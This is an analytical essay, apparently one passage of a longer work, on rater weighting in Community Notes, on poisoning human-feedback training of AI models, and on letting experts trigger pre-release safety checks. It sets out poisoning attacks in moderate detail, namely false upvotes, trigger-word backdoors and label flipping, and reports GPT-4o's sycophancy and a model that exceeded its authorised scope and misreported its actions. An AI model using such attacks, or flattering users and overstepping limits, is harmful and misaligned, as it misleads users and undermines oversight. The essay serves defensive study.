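The standard algorithm adjusts for raters' leniency and viewpoint, then gives every rater the same influence on a note's helpfulness score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, by Mohak Goyal, Nishka Arora and Ashish Goel, multiplies the note's helpfulness by a separate weight for each rater. The method subtracts the parts of a rater's ratings that leniency and viewpoint explain, then measures how closely the remainder follows the notes' estimated helpfulness. Like peer prediction, it has no outside source of right answers.

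Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. Most weights stayed near 1, the weight everyone has in the standard algorithm. The lowest 1% of raters had weights below 0.48, and the highest 1% had weights above 1.45. For raters with at least 500 ratings, weights estimated from two random halves of each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so the weights seem to measure something stable about a person.

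The new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard algorithm's accuracy, which could shorten the delays. In simulated attacks, 100 groups of raters each gave the lowest rating to popular notes from the other side. These attacks moved the notes' scores less under the new method than under the standard algorithm: 8% less with ten raters in each group, 39% less with forty and 31% less with eighty.

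"Accuracy" in the first of these results means closeness to the same model's estimate a few days later, after most of the ratings had arrived. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would do well on this test, so they ran another with artificial notes of known quality. When 30% of raters were bad, the new method reduced the average squared error from 0.194 to 0.143.

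This answers only part of the objection, because the test included no raters who were right where most people were wrong. The bad raters in the artificial data followed their politics, voted at random or always gave the same rating, while all the good raters responded to a note's true quality.

Suppose that, after the adjustments, such a person's judgments equal the estimated helpfulness of most notes but are the exact opposite for a share *q* of them. If the notes' scores are all about equally far from zero, the formula gives this rater a weight of about 1 − 2*q*, whether the rater or the crowd is mistaken. Someone who disagrees about one note in a hundred has a weight of 0.98, someone who disagrees about a quarter of them has 0.5, and someone who disagrees about half has zero.

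An electrician who objects to one note about a heater therefore loses almost no influence, but one who mostly rates notes about wiring, where the crowd is often wrong, loses most of their influence on the subject they know best.

Goyal and colleagues reply that an expert who spots a flaw will have a high weight if and when the crowd's later ratings agree. Their method judges raters only by the crowd's later opinion, whereas the Influence Limiter compares them with what a person reports after trying the item. Reducing the expert's weight until the crowd agrees also makes the estimate slower to change.

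Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model can predict more easily, including those who consistently disagree with the majority. This reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%. Goyal and colleagues object that the most predictable raters are often committed partisans, and in their data this weight rose sharply with the strength of a rater's political viewpoint. The weighting would not necessarily help the electricians, because the predicted rating includes the note's estimated helpfulness. Raters who disagree with the crowd therefore still look unpredictable unless their political viewpoint explains the disagreement.

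### Whether a correct minority can be heard

Suppose a post says that the heater is safe, and an electrician writes a note saying that its wire will overheat. In each camp, the 20% who are electricians approve the note and the other 80% reject it. The approximation from the earlier example gives the note a score of 0.20 − 0.34 = −0.14. X would withhold the note and also label it unhelpful, because its score is below the threshold for that label, which is about −0.05.

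The score is the same if all the electricians belong to one camp and make up 40% of it, because the average approval rate is still 20%. Bridging prevents a camp from imposing its own mistakes, but it has no effect on a mistake that most people in both camps share.

A whole camp can also be right while the other is wrong. If everyone in A approves a note and everyone in B rejects it, the score is 0.16 and the note stays hidden. However good its evidence, the note appears only if about half of B also approves it. The same requirement stops A from publishing a falsehood, and a small camp can block a large one as easily as a large one can block it.

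Some minorities fall outside both camps. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 213 million ratings with a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The standard model scores the most divisive of these notes as only mildly partisan and not very helpful, and loses the information that one set of raters consistently supports them.

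Adding the second line to the model would not be enough to publish these notes, because their helpfulness scores stay low, though some may deserve those scores. X would also have to change its rule for publishing notes. Requiring agreement across both lines would hold back more notes, while accepting agreement across either would publish more.

Selvam and colleagues warn that extra lines might represent differences in writing style or humour, and Goyal and colleagues expect them to add mostly noise. However, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6.0%, though a third reduced it by only 0.3%. Two lines therefore seem justified, but electricians who disagree with everyone else about a few heaters are unlikely ever to have their own line.

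Such a group's best chance is that others don't rate the note, since only people who rate it affect its score. If the satisfied customers ignore the note and eight electricians from each camp approve it, it can pass. An organised campaign can exploit low turnout in the same way, and X's newest safeguard is meant to stop it. Selvam and colleagues describe how X recalculates the score using only ratings it has asked contributors to give, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If the people it asks have never looked inside a heater, the safeguard will block the electricians' note too.

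## When a few ratings retrain an AI model

Low turnout can let a small group publish a Community Note that most users would have rejected. It has a similar effect when developers train an AI model on users' votes. Millions of people may vote, but very few vote on answers about a rare disease, so a few hundred consistent votes may face almost no opposing ones. An attacker could cast such votes to make the model mislead other people, whereas the strategic annotators described earlier lie only to get responses they like.

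### Why more users may not dilute a few votes

Suppose users compare two answers about a rare disease, one right and one wrong, and *s* is the wrong answer's score minus the right one's. If *k* votes favour the wrong answer and *m* favour the right one, training with the Bradley–Terry formula picks the *s* that minimises

*k* · ln(1 + e^(−*s*)) + *m* · ln(1 + e^*s*) + the error on all other votes.

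If the other votes don't depend on *s*, the last term is constant and the minimum is at *s* = ln(*k*/*m*). With 100 false votes and 5 honest ones, *s* is about 3.0, which gives the wrong answer a 95% chance of winning. The result is the same whether there are two thousand other votes or two million, and using the average instead of the total doesn't change it either.

This is the same situation as the toaster with three honest ratings, where attackers only had to outnumber the people who had rated it. But an AI model uses the same internal parameters for many subjects, so votes about other subjects could still pull the model back towards the right answer. Only experiments can show how large this effect is.

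### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can write prompts and vote on answers but cannot write the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. The researchers simulated these votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained a model on the mixture. Their main training method, KTO, learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on individual answers.

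In the first test, 200 of 2,000 training examples promoted a made-up animal. When the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. This rose to 65% when the attacker had also included the question that users would later ask. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not notice the attack.

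Another test used false financial news, such as reports of a sudden crash in share prices. The model chose the false story 34% of the time without poisoned examples and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while most clean feedback pushes in unrelated directions and so does not cancel them.

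A model that guessed would choose the false statement half the time, so 51% may mean that the model had lost its preference for the truth without learning to prefer the false statement. The 65% and 73% figures are better evidence that it had learned something false.

Most of the attacks also failed when the model had to answer in its own words. It went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news even with up to 2,000 poisoned examples in the training data. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the false content. But the attack on computer code worked, and with 200 poisoned examples the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows.

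The effects were much weaker with a second training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The figures were only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although the paper calls the results comparable. The main results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and commercial services may have safeguards that the simulation lacked. The experiments are good evidence that a few votes can shift a model's choice between two answers, but weaker evidence that they can change what it tells ordinary users.

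### Number or share

Early research on poisoned feedback usually reported the share of false data. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (about 210) reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the word was present. The final AI model was harder to corrupt, since about 5% of the comparisons had to be false for the attack to survive both stages of training, though a smaller share was enough if the attacker kept to one topic. *SAFER* (2025) describes later attacks that succeeded by poisoning 0.5% of the data or reversing 0.3% of the labels.

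When dataset size is fixed, the share and number of false examples rise together, so such results can't show which matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied them separately. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

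The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. However, these attackers wrote the poisoned examples themselves, which a voter cannot do, and relied on a phrase that honest data would rarely contain. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

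The share matters again if the attacker wants to change something that honest data cover well. Nika, Nöther and colleagues calculated how many false comparisons an attacker must add to impose a complete set of behaviours, and found that the number depends on how much data the developer already has (*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, 2025). Yang, Xu and Lai summarise this result by saying that the number grows in proportion to the original dataset (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026).

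Their own theorem helps to reconcile the two findings. It covers a simplified form of DPO and an attacker who reverses existing labels to make training end at a chosen target model. The attacker must reverse at least

‖*g*‖ / (2β)

labels, where β is a training setting and ‖*g*‖ is the strength with which the clean data would pull the model away from the target. Any comparison that the target model and the honestly trained model treat alike adds nothing to this pull. If the target differs only on a rare disease, a million extra votes about poetry leave the minimum unchanged. If it differs on everything, every honest vote resists the attack, and the minimum rises with the size of the dataset.

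Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. The second model now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

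Their explanation is that the second model could not learn from the first dataset whether the hidden trait belonged to the number task or to the name. The clean lists had the same task without the name or the trait, so training linked the trait to the name. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect. Clarke and colleagues used small models and written examples, not votes, but their results suggest that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of feedback on its own could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

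### Ten specialists and a cap on each user

Suppose a model recommends the wrong treatment for a rare disease. Ten specialists notice, and each casts ten votes for the right treatment over the wrong one. If nobody else votes on the subject, their 100 votes could change the model's recommendation, just as 100 false votes could. The specialists may even have an advantage over attackers, because a model trained on the medical literature has probably already learned the right treatment. The low turnout that makes the attack possible also gives these specialists a better chance than the electricians had against eighty satisfied customers.

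Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. Other researchers have measured the downsides of some defences across a whole dataset, but the effects on the ten specialists have to be inferred.

The simplest defence is to keep at most *b* examples from each user. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial data without revealing private information, describes this cap and notes that keeping more than one example per person often gives a larger and more varied dataset. With a cap of five, the ten specialists would keep 50 of their 100 votes, while an attacker with one account would keep only 5. An attacker who could open twenty accounts, however, could keep up to 100 votes and outvote the specialists.

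A stricter version, user-level differential privacy, limits what the trained model can reveal about any one person. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to preference training. Apart from a small allowance for failure, it requires that changing all of one user's votes multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. If ten users' votes change, the limit is e^(10ε).

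If ε is 0.1, ten users can multiply a probability by at most about 2.7. If the trained model would have had a 5% chance of recommending the right treatment had the ten specialists voted the other way, their real votes could raise that chance to at most about 14%. If ε is 1, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is too loose to restrict ten users, whether they are specialists or fake accounts.

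### Training that allows for false votes

Corruption-robust preference learning assumes that up to a fraction ε of the data may be false in any way (this ε is unrelated to the one in the privacy definition). *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, in closely related problems, the best possible guarantees allow an error that grows in proportion to ε. Such a guarantee gives little protection to rare subjects. If the developer allows for 1% false data and the disease accounts for 0.01% of all the data, the model could be wrong about the disease every time and still be well within the permitted error.

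Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, measured the drawbacks of a method that calculates how much reversing each comparison's label would affect training. The method then drops the *K* comparisons with the largest possible effect, where *K* is the assumed maximum number of false labels. They tested it with simple models on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, reversing 30% of the labels. The table shows how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on the true labels, where 0 means no difference.

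| Training method | Labels reversed at random | Labels with the largest effect reversed | Labels reversed to reach a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Drop 48,000 comparisons | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Drop them and penalise change | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correct for random mistakes | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The last method, designed for honest mistakes, was the best when errors were random, but against the targeted attack it did far worse than having no defence. Dropping comparisons worked very well when the attacker had chosen exactly those comparisons, but it made the targeted attack slightly more harmful. When the developer dropped 48,000 comparisons without any attack, the resulting model was 0.018 away from the one trained on all the comparisons. Yang and colleagues also found that when attackers reversed fewer than about 20% of the labels,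 the defences with a penalty could distort the model more than the attack did.

These figures are averages over 5,000 prompts, so we can learn almost nothing from them about one rare disease. The method ranks comparisons by how different the two answers are, regardless of which one won. It drops the specialists' comparisons if the right and wrong treatments lead to very different answers, and keeps them if the answers are similar. It would treat false votes on the same answers the same way.

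The penalty for changing the model gave most of the protection against the targeted attack. Used alone, it reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. But it also restores the dilution that was missing from the first calculation, because the method averages the error over all *N* votes while the penalty stays the same size. Suppose the model starts out indifferent between the two treatments, and the answers differ by one unit in a feature that no other comparison involves. If all 100 votes favour the right treatment, its final lead *s* satisfies

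(100/*N*) · 1/(1 + e^*s*) = 0.001 · *s*,

where 0.001 is the strength of the penalty in the experiment.

| Total votes | Chance that the model prefers the right treatment |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 79% |
| 160,000 | 57% |
| 1,600,000 | 51% |

The penalty would limit the influence of 100 false votes by the same amount. A developer can therefore make a small group's influence depend on its share of all votes, but the specialists' correction then has less effect as the service becomes more popular.

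### Filtering by agreement

Developers have long disagreed about whether to select annotators by their rate of agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. One selected annotators this way, while the other, at Anthropic, removed only a few people whose work was very poor, hoping that varied data would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully filtered set. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that their annotators agreed 63% of the time, so a strict filter would have removed a lot of data. Another team relied on a "super group" of annotators who often agreed with experts.

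A related filter removes people who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. These results do not show which verdicts were right, and whether the filter would improve a reward model is an open question.

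The ten specialists would pass a test of self-consistency if they all knew the disease well. They would probably also pass a test of how often they agree with other people, since most of their votes on other subjects would match everyone else's. A filter that checks each vote separately is more likely to reject them. If ninety patients have upvoted an answer recommending the wrong treatment because it was clear and reassuring, the filter would discard the specialists' votes and keep the patients'. If only the specialists have voted, the filter would keep their votes because they agree with one another, but it would keep the votes of ten fake accounts for the same reason.

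### Separating prompts from votes, or removing the votes

Rando and Tramèr suggest that one annotator could write the prompt while another ranks the responses. This would make their own attack harder, as well as the one Hillel and colleagues tested, because each relies on one person doing both tasks. It would not stop an attacker who only reverses the labels on existing comparisons, and specialists would no longer rank the responses to their own questions. If ten of 10,000 annotators know the disease and the platform assigns questions at random, a question about it has a 0.1% chance of reaching one of them.

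Developers can also train a model without outside votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method, GRPO, that scores a model's answers with automatic rules, such as whether a calculation gives the correct result. When a single trusted organisation runs the training, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. But the specialists have no votes either, so they could correct the model only by persuading the developer to change the rules or the answer key. Simple rules also can't check the answers to many medical questions.

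### Reviewing concentrated feedback

A developer could look for many votes on a narrow subject that come from a few accounts and all push in the same direction. *SAFER* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find the comparisons that most affect a reward model's judgments about safety. The same technique can help an attacker choose the few labels whose reversal would do the most damage.

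Such a search would flag the ten specialists as readily as ten fake accounts. If the developer deleted all the flagged votes, the model would keep recommending the wrong treatment. If a doctor with access to the relevant research checked the claim instead, only the specialists' votes would count. Unlike a cap or a filter, this check uses evidence from outside the votes, so identical votes can lead to different results.

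The amount of work it would take in a feedback system of this kind is unknown but probably manageable. An attack on a rare subject works because many votes support the same claim, so a reviewer can settle a hundred votes by checking that claim once. Attackers could respond by promoting false claims about hundreds of subjects, and a reviewer would then have to check each claim separately. Like the safety office's inspectors, the reviewer must also know enough to recognise the error.

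## Letting a few experts trigger a check on an AI system

Honest feedback can also make a model worse, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025 without any attack on the system. OpenAI released an update that had done well in tests and pleased the users who tried it, although a few expert testers had sensed that something was wrong. If those testers could have required a closer look, but not decided its result, OpenAI might have caught the problem before release. Whether experts should have this right depends on how often their warnings are correct and how much work it takes to check them.

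### The GPT-4o update

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company's early conclusion was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers.

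A new signal can have this effect even with less than half the weight. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If training uses a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the weight.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Giving these tasks to different people would make some poisoning attacks harder and, if he is right, might also reduce sycophancy.

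Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests generally gave good results. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test). The users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, didn't report sycophancy, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

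The company chose the numbers over the testers' judgement. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, realised by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. A few days later it described the release as "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and to block launches based on qualitative signals, such as testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

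### What one case can show

More votes would not have revealed the fault, because users liked the answers that caused it. Like the electricians among the satisfied heater customers, the testers noticed a problem that most users missed, but they couldn't say exactly what it was.

The vagueness of the testers' warning matters because such unease may be common. Lambert writes that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about models that turned out to be fine, and the value of their warning depends on how often that happened.

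Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those. If they also feel uneasy about 5% of sound updates, a warning has a 64% chance of being right. If they feel uneasy about 30% of sound updates, the chance is only 23%. A case like GPT-4o would occur from time to time under either assumption, so it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

The case is also public because the release went wrong. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and kept the old version, nobody could have proved them right, and the decision would probably have looked overcautious. A company could measure how reliable such warnings are by recording each one before launch, along with the tester's confidence, and comparing the records with what users later found. The comparison would have to include models released despite a warning, since users can't find faults in a model that was never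 released.

### Later decisions at OpenAI

Two decisions in 2026 give some evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company was using internally on a limited scale. When the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, OpenAI paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, improved training and monitoring, and restored limited access.

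In this case the company stopped when it saw a problem and built a test for it, which is close to what the GPT-4o release lacked. But the failures here were specific actions, which are easier to act on than a feeling that something is wrong. The pause also affected only a limited internal trial, so it was presumably much less disruptive than delaying a product.

The other decision did affect a product. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported in September that the company was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model.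 Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken.

In May 2025 OpenAI said it used its tests for deception mostly to track overall progress, not to block launches. The September decision is therefore good evidence that the company now treats bad behaviour as a reason not to release a model. It is weak evidence for the other half of the promise, because the measured results supported the researchers' concerns. In April 2025 the numbers were good and only the testers were uneasy, and neither of the 2026 decisions involved the same choice.

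OpenAI's formal rules don't give its experts a right to stop anything. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, keeps the earlier framework as the foundation of the company's approach. An expert who disagrees with the leadership can advise it, but the leadership decides whether to keep the company's promise to act on that advice.

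### Trained raters and the crowd

A right to demand a check is most useful when held by people who notice what others miss, and being called an expert is not enough to show that someone does. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of AI-generated images by two groups. Members of a diverse crowd scored how harmful each image was, from 0 to 4. Trained raters, labelled experts in the dataset, followed detailed guidelines and marked each image safe or unsafe.

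The researchers calculated two measures for each demographic group in the crowd. One is roughly the chance that the group gave a harmful image a higher score than a harmless one. The other is whether images were more likely to be harmful with each step up the group's scale. Someone has to decide which images are harmful to calculate either measure, and the results depended on who decided.

Groups of Black raters did worst on both measures when the rest of the crowd set the standard, but not when the trained raters set it. In that case, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on the measure of steps. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may judge severity differently from historically marginalised groups, while the guidelines may have covered those groups' concerns.

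A platform that weighted raters by their agreement with the crowd would have reduced the influence of Black raters, and one that used agreement with the trained raters would have reduced the influence of other minorities. The study has no independent standard of harm, so it can't show which raters were right or how often the trained ones caught something the crowd missed. But it shows that a group can look unreliable by one reasonable standard and ordinary by another, which is a reason to let such a group ask for a check before the platform discounts its ratings.

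### Complaints that AI judges miss

Ordinary users also notice faults, and a written complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how useful such complaints are. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had an AI model damage each answer in four ways. In one example, the model removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts from a database, so the command would have deleted every account.

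Another model then tried to improve each damaged answer, once with a complaint about the fault and once without. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault, and asked an AI judge to compare the two revisions. The last column of the table shows how often the judge preferred the revision that fixed the fault.

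| Answers | Model that revised them | Success without the complaint | Success with the complaint | Judge preferred the successful revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately damaged | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Deliberately damaged | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so a figure of 34% doesn't mean it chose the worse answer in the other 66% of cases. The results for real conversations are less reliable than the others, because an AI decided which revisions had succeeded. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with a human check was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real conversations.

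The judge model was shown the complaint when it decided whether a revision had fixed the fault, but not when it compared the two revisions. It could recognise a correction when it had the complaint, but often missed it otherwise. This suggests that a warning can be valuable because it shows the checker where to look, even if it proves nothing by itself. Repeating the usual tests after a warning would leave that information unused.

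If every complaint triggered a check, many checks would still be unnecessary. An AI filter classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question, and a human reviewer mostly agreed with its decisions. Many of the rest expressed personal preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan.

User feedback misled OpenAI in 2025 but helped in these experiments. A likely reason is that others can test a complaint that a command is missing a condition, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that somebody was pleased.

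### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use several AI judges in place of human raters. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten such judges. Each judge scored answers for a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The researchers aimed to predict the scores an AI model would give when simulating people such as a child, a professor or a chief executive.

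The average of the ten judges' scores explained about 50% of the variation in the simulated people's scores, and a combination learned from examples explained about 58%. When the researchers made some judges too harsh, too generous or likely to avoid the ends of the scale, the average lost up to 40% of its predictive power, while the learned combination was much more stable. But the learned combination depends on the scores it learns from, and it explained less than 40% of the variation when half of the simulated people avoided extreme scores.

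The judges of honesty and harmlessness were among those that contributed least to the learned combination's predictions. This ranking is only a rough guide, because Sprejer and colleagues measured contribution by statistical significance, which shows how strong the evidence is that a judge matters, not how much it matters. Still, the result makes sense if people rarely think about harm when they score an answer, because a rule trained to imitate their scores would then give little weight to the harmlessness judge.

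Giving the harmlessness judge more weight would make the combined score worse at predicting what people like. A developer could instead leave the score alone and have a person check any answer that the judge marks very low. The judge can then trigger a check even if it has almost no influence on the score.

### Experts who disagree

Experts often disagree on hard questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

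Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated agreement at 77%. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

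The best AI model at the time, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs. AI judges therefore seem a poor substitute for experts on questions of this kind.

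The study also suggests that experts' warnings would be more reliable if experts discussed their concerns with a colleague and stated how confident they were before raising an alarm. The conversation would remove simple misreadings with little effort. But if the colleague could also stop the alarm, an expert who had seen something new would again have to persuade someone who hadn't. Agreement between researchers also doesn't prove they are right, and the 92 pairs leave out the closest calls, where a lone dissenter might have had the most to add.

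### What a check is worth

Suppose any verified expert can demand a check before an AI system is released, but can't change the system's score. The developer investigates the reported problem and uses what it finds to decide whether to go ahead with the release.

Let *H* be the harm that a faulty system would do if released, *c* the cost of a check, including the delay, and *p* the chance that the warning is right. If a check always finds a real fault in time to fix it, it is worthwhile when

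*p* × *H* > *c*.

If the harm is 100 units and a check costs 5, checking is worthwhile only when the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. If the chance is 10%, a check prevents 10 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile even though nine out of ten warnings are wrong. If the chance is 2%, a check prevents only 2 units on average, which is less than it costs.

In the GPT-4o example, even testers who felt uneasy about 30% of sound updates would be right in 23% of their warnings, well above the 5% needed. Their warning could therefore justify a check, but not cancelling the update.

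In this formula, *H* is only the harm that a check would prevent. If a company would quickly notice a fault after release and could easily reverse it, *H* is small and the check is less valuable. For example, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, which limited the damage. A check is most valuable when the harm is permanent or when nobody would notice the fault for a long time.

Attackers can copy an honest expert's alarm word for word, just as they can copy honest ratings, so the developer has to respond to real and false alarms in the same way. But if alarms only trigger checks, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary check, and a check can uncover evidence that the reports don't contain. Twenty dishonest experts could then only cause delays, whereas they might get a dangerous system released if they could change the score.

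The right to trigger a check protects only against allowing an unsafe system. It doesn't help a minority that correctly believes a blocked system is safe, although a developer could give experts a similar right to have a blocked system tested again.

### Limiting false alarms

A right to demand checks can become ineffective if people use it too often. If honest experts raise ten alarms a year, one of which is right, and attackers add forty false ones, the share of alarms that are right falls from one in ten to one in fifty.

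| Alarms in a year | Share that are right | Cost of checks | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 2% | 250 | 100 | −150 |

The developer could respond by ignoring all alarms, which would save the 250 but let the real fault through. It would do better to limit how many alarms each person may raise. If *A* dishonest experts may each raise *k* alarms a year, the most they can cost the developer is

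*A* × *k* × *c*.

If each person can raise only one alarm per year, five dishonest experts can waste at most 25 units. The ten honest alarms and five false ones use 75 units in total and prevent 100 units of harm, for a net benefit of 25. The system breaks even with ten dishonest experts and has a net loss with more. Like any limit per account, this one works only if the developer verifies identities.

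An honest expert who finds two serious faults in a year would also run out of alarms. The developer could return an alarm to anyone whose warning proves right. However, a warning may be worth raising even if it has a 90% chance of being wrong. If experts think they are that likely to lose their only alarm, some will save it for a fault they feel surer about and stay silent about the next case like GPT-4o.

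Fines for false alarms need the same care. With the numbers above, an expert should speak up whenever a warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. Experts who lose one unit for a false alarm will speak up at that threshold only if they gain at least 19 for a correct warning, because a 5% chance of gaining 19 units balances a 95% chance of losing one. A harsher fine would deter attackers, but it would also silence experts whose doubts are worth checking.

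### How many experts must agree

Requiring more than one expert to support an alarm reduces false alarms, but a fault can then go unchecked because only one expert noticed it. Suppose 20 experts examine each system independently. Each has a 10% chance of noticing a serious fault if there is one, and a 2% chance of wrongly reporting one if there isn't. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 have a fault. The table uses the same costs as before.

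| Experts needed for an alarm | Faulty systems that get a check (out of 50) | Sound systems that get a check (out of 950) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 316 | about 2,600 |
| 2 | 30 | 57 | about 2,600 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 | about 1,500 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring half of the twenty experts to agree would make the right to trigger a check useless, because ten people will almost never all notice a fault that each has only a 10% chance of noticing. Requiring one expert gives about the same benefit as requiring two. Two would be better if checks were more expensive, and one would be better if faults did more harm.

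Dishonest experts are a reason to require two experts to trigger a check, since an attacker would then need twice as many people for each false alarm. But the calculation assumes that experts notice faults independently, which is unlikely if they all learned the same methods and run the same tests. Someone with a different background may then be the only one who notices a fault, and requiring a second supporter would prevent that person from triggering a check.

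### A drug reviewer and an outside laboratory

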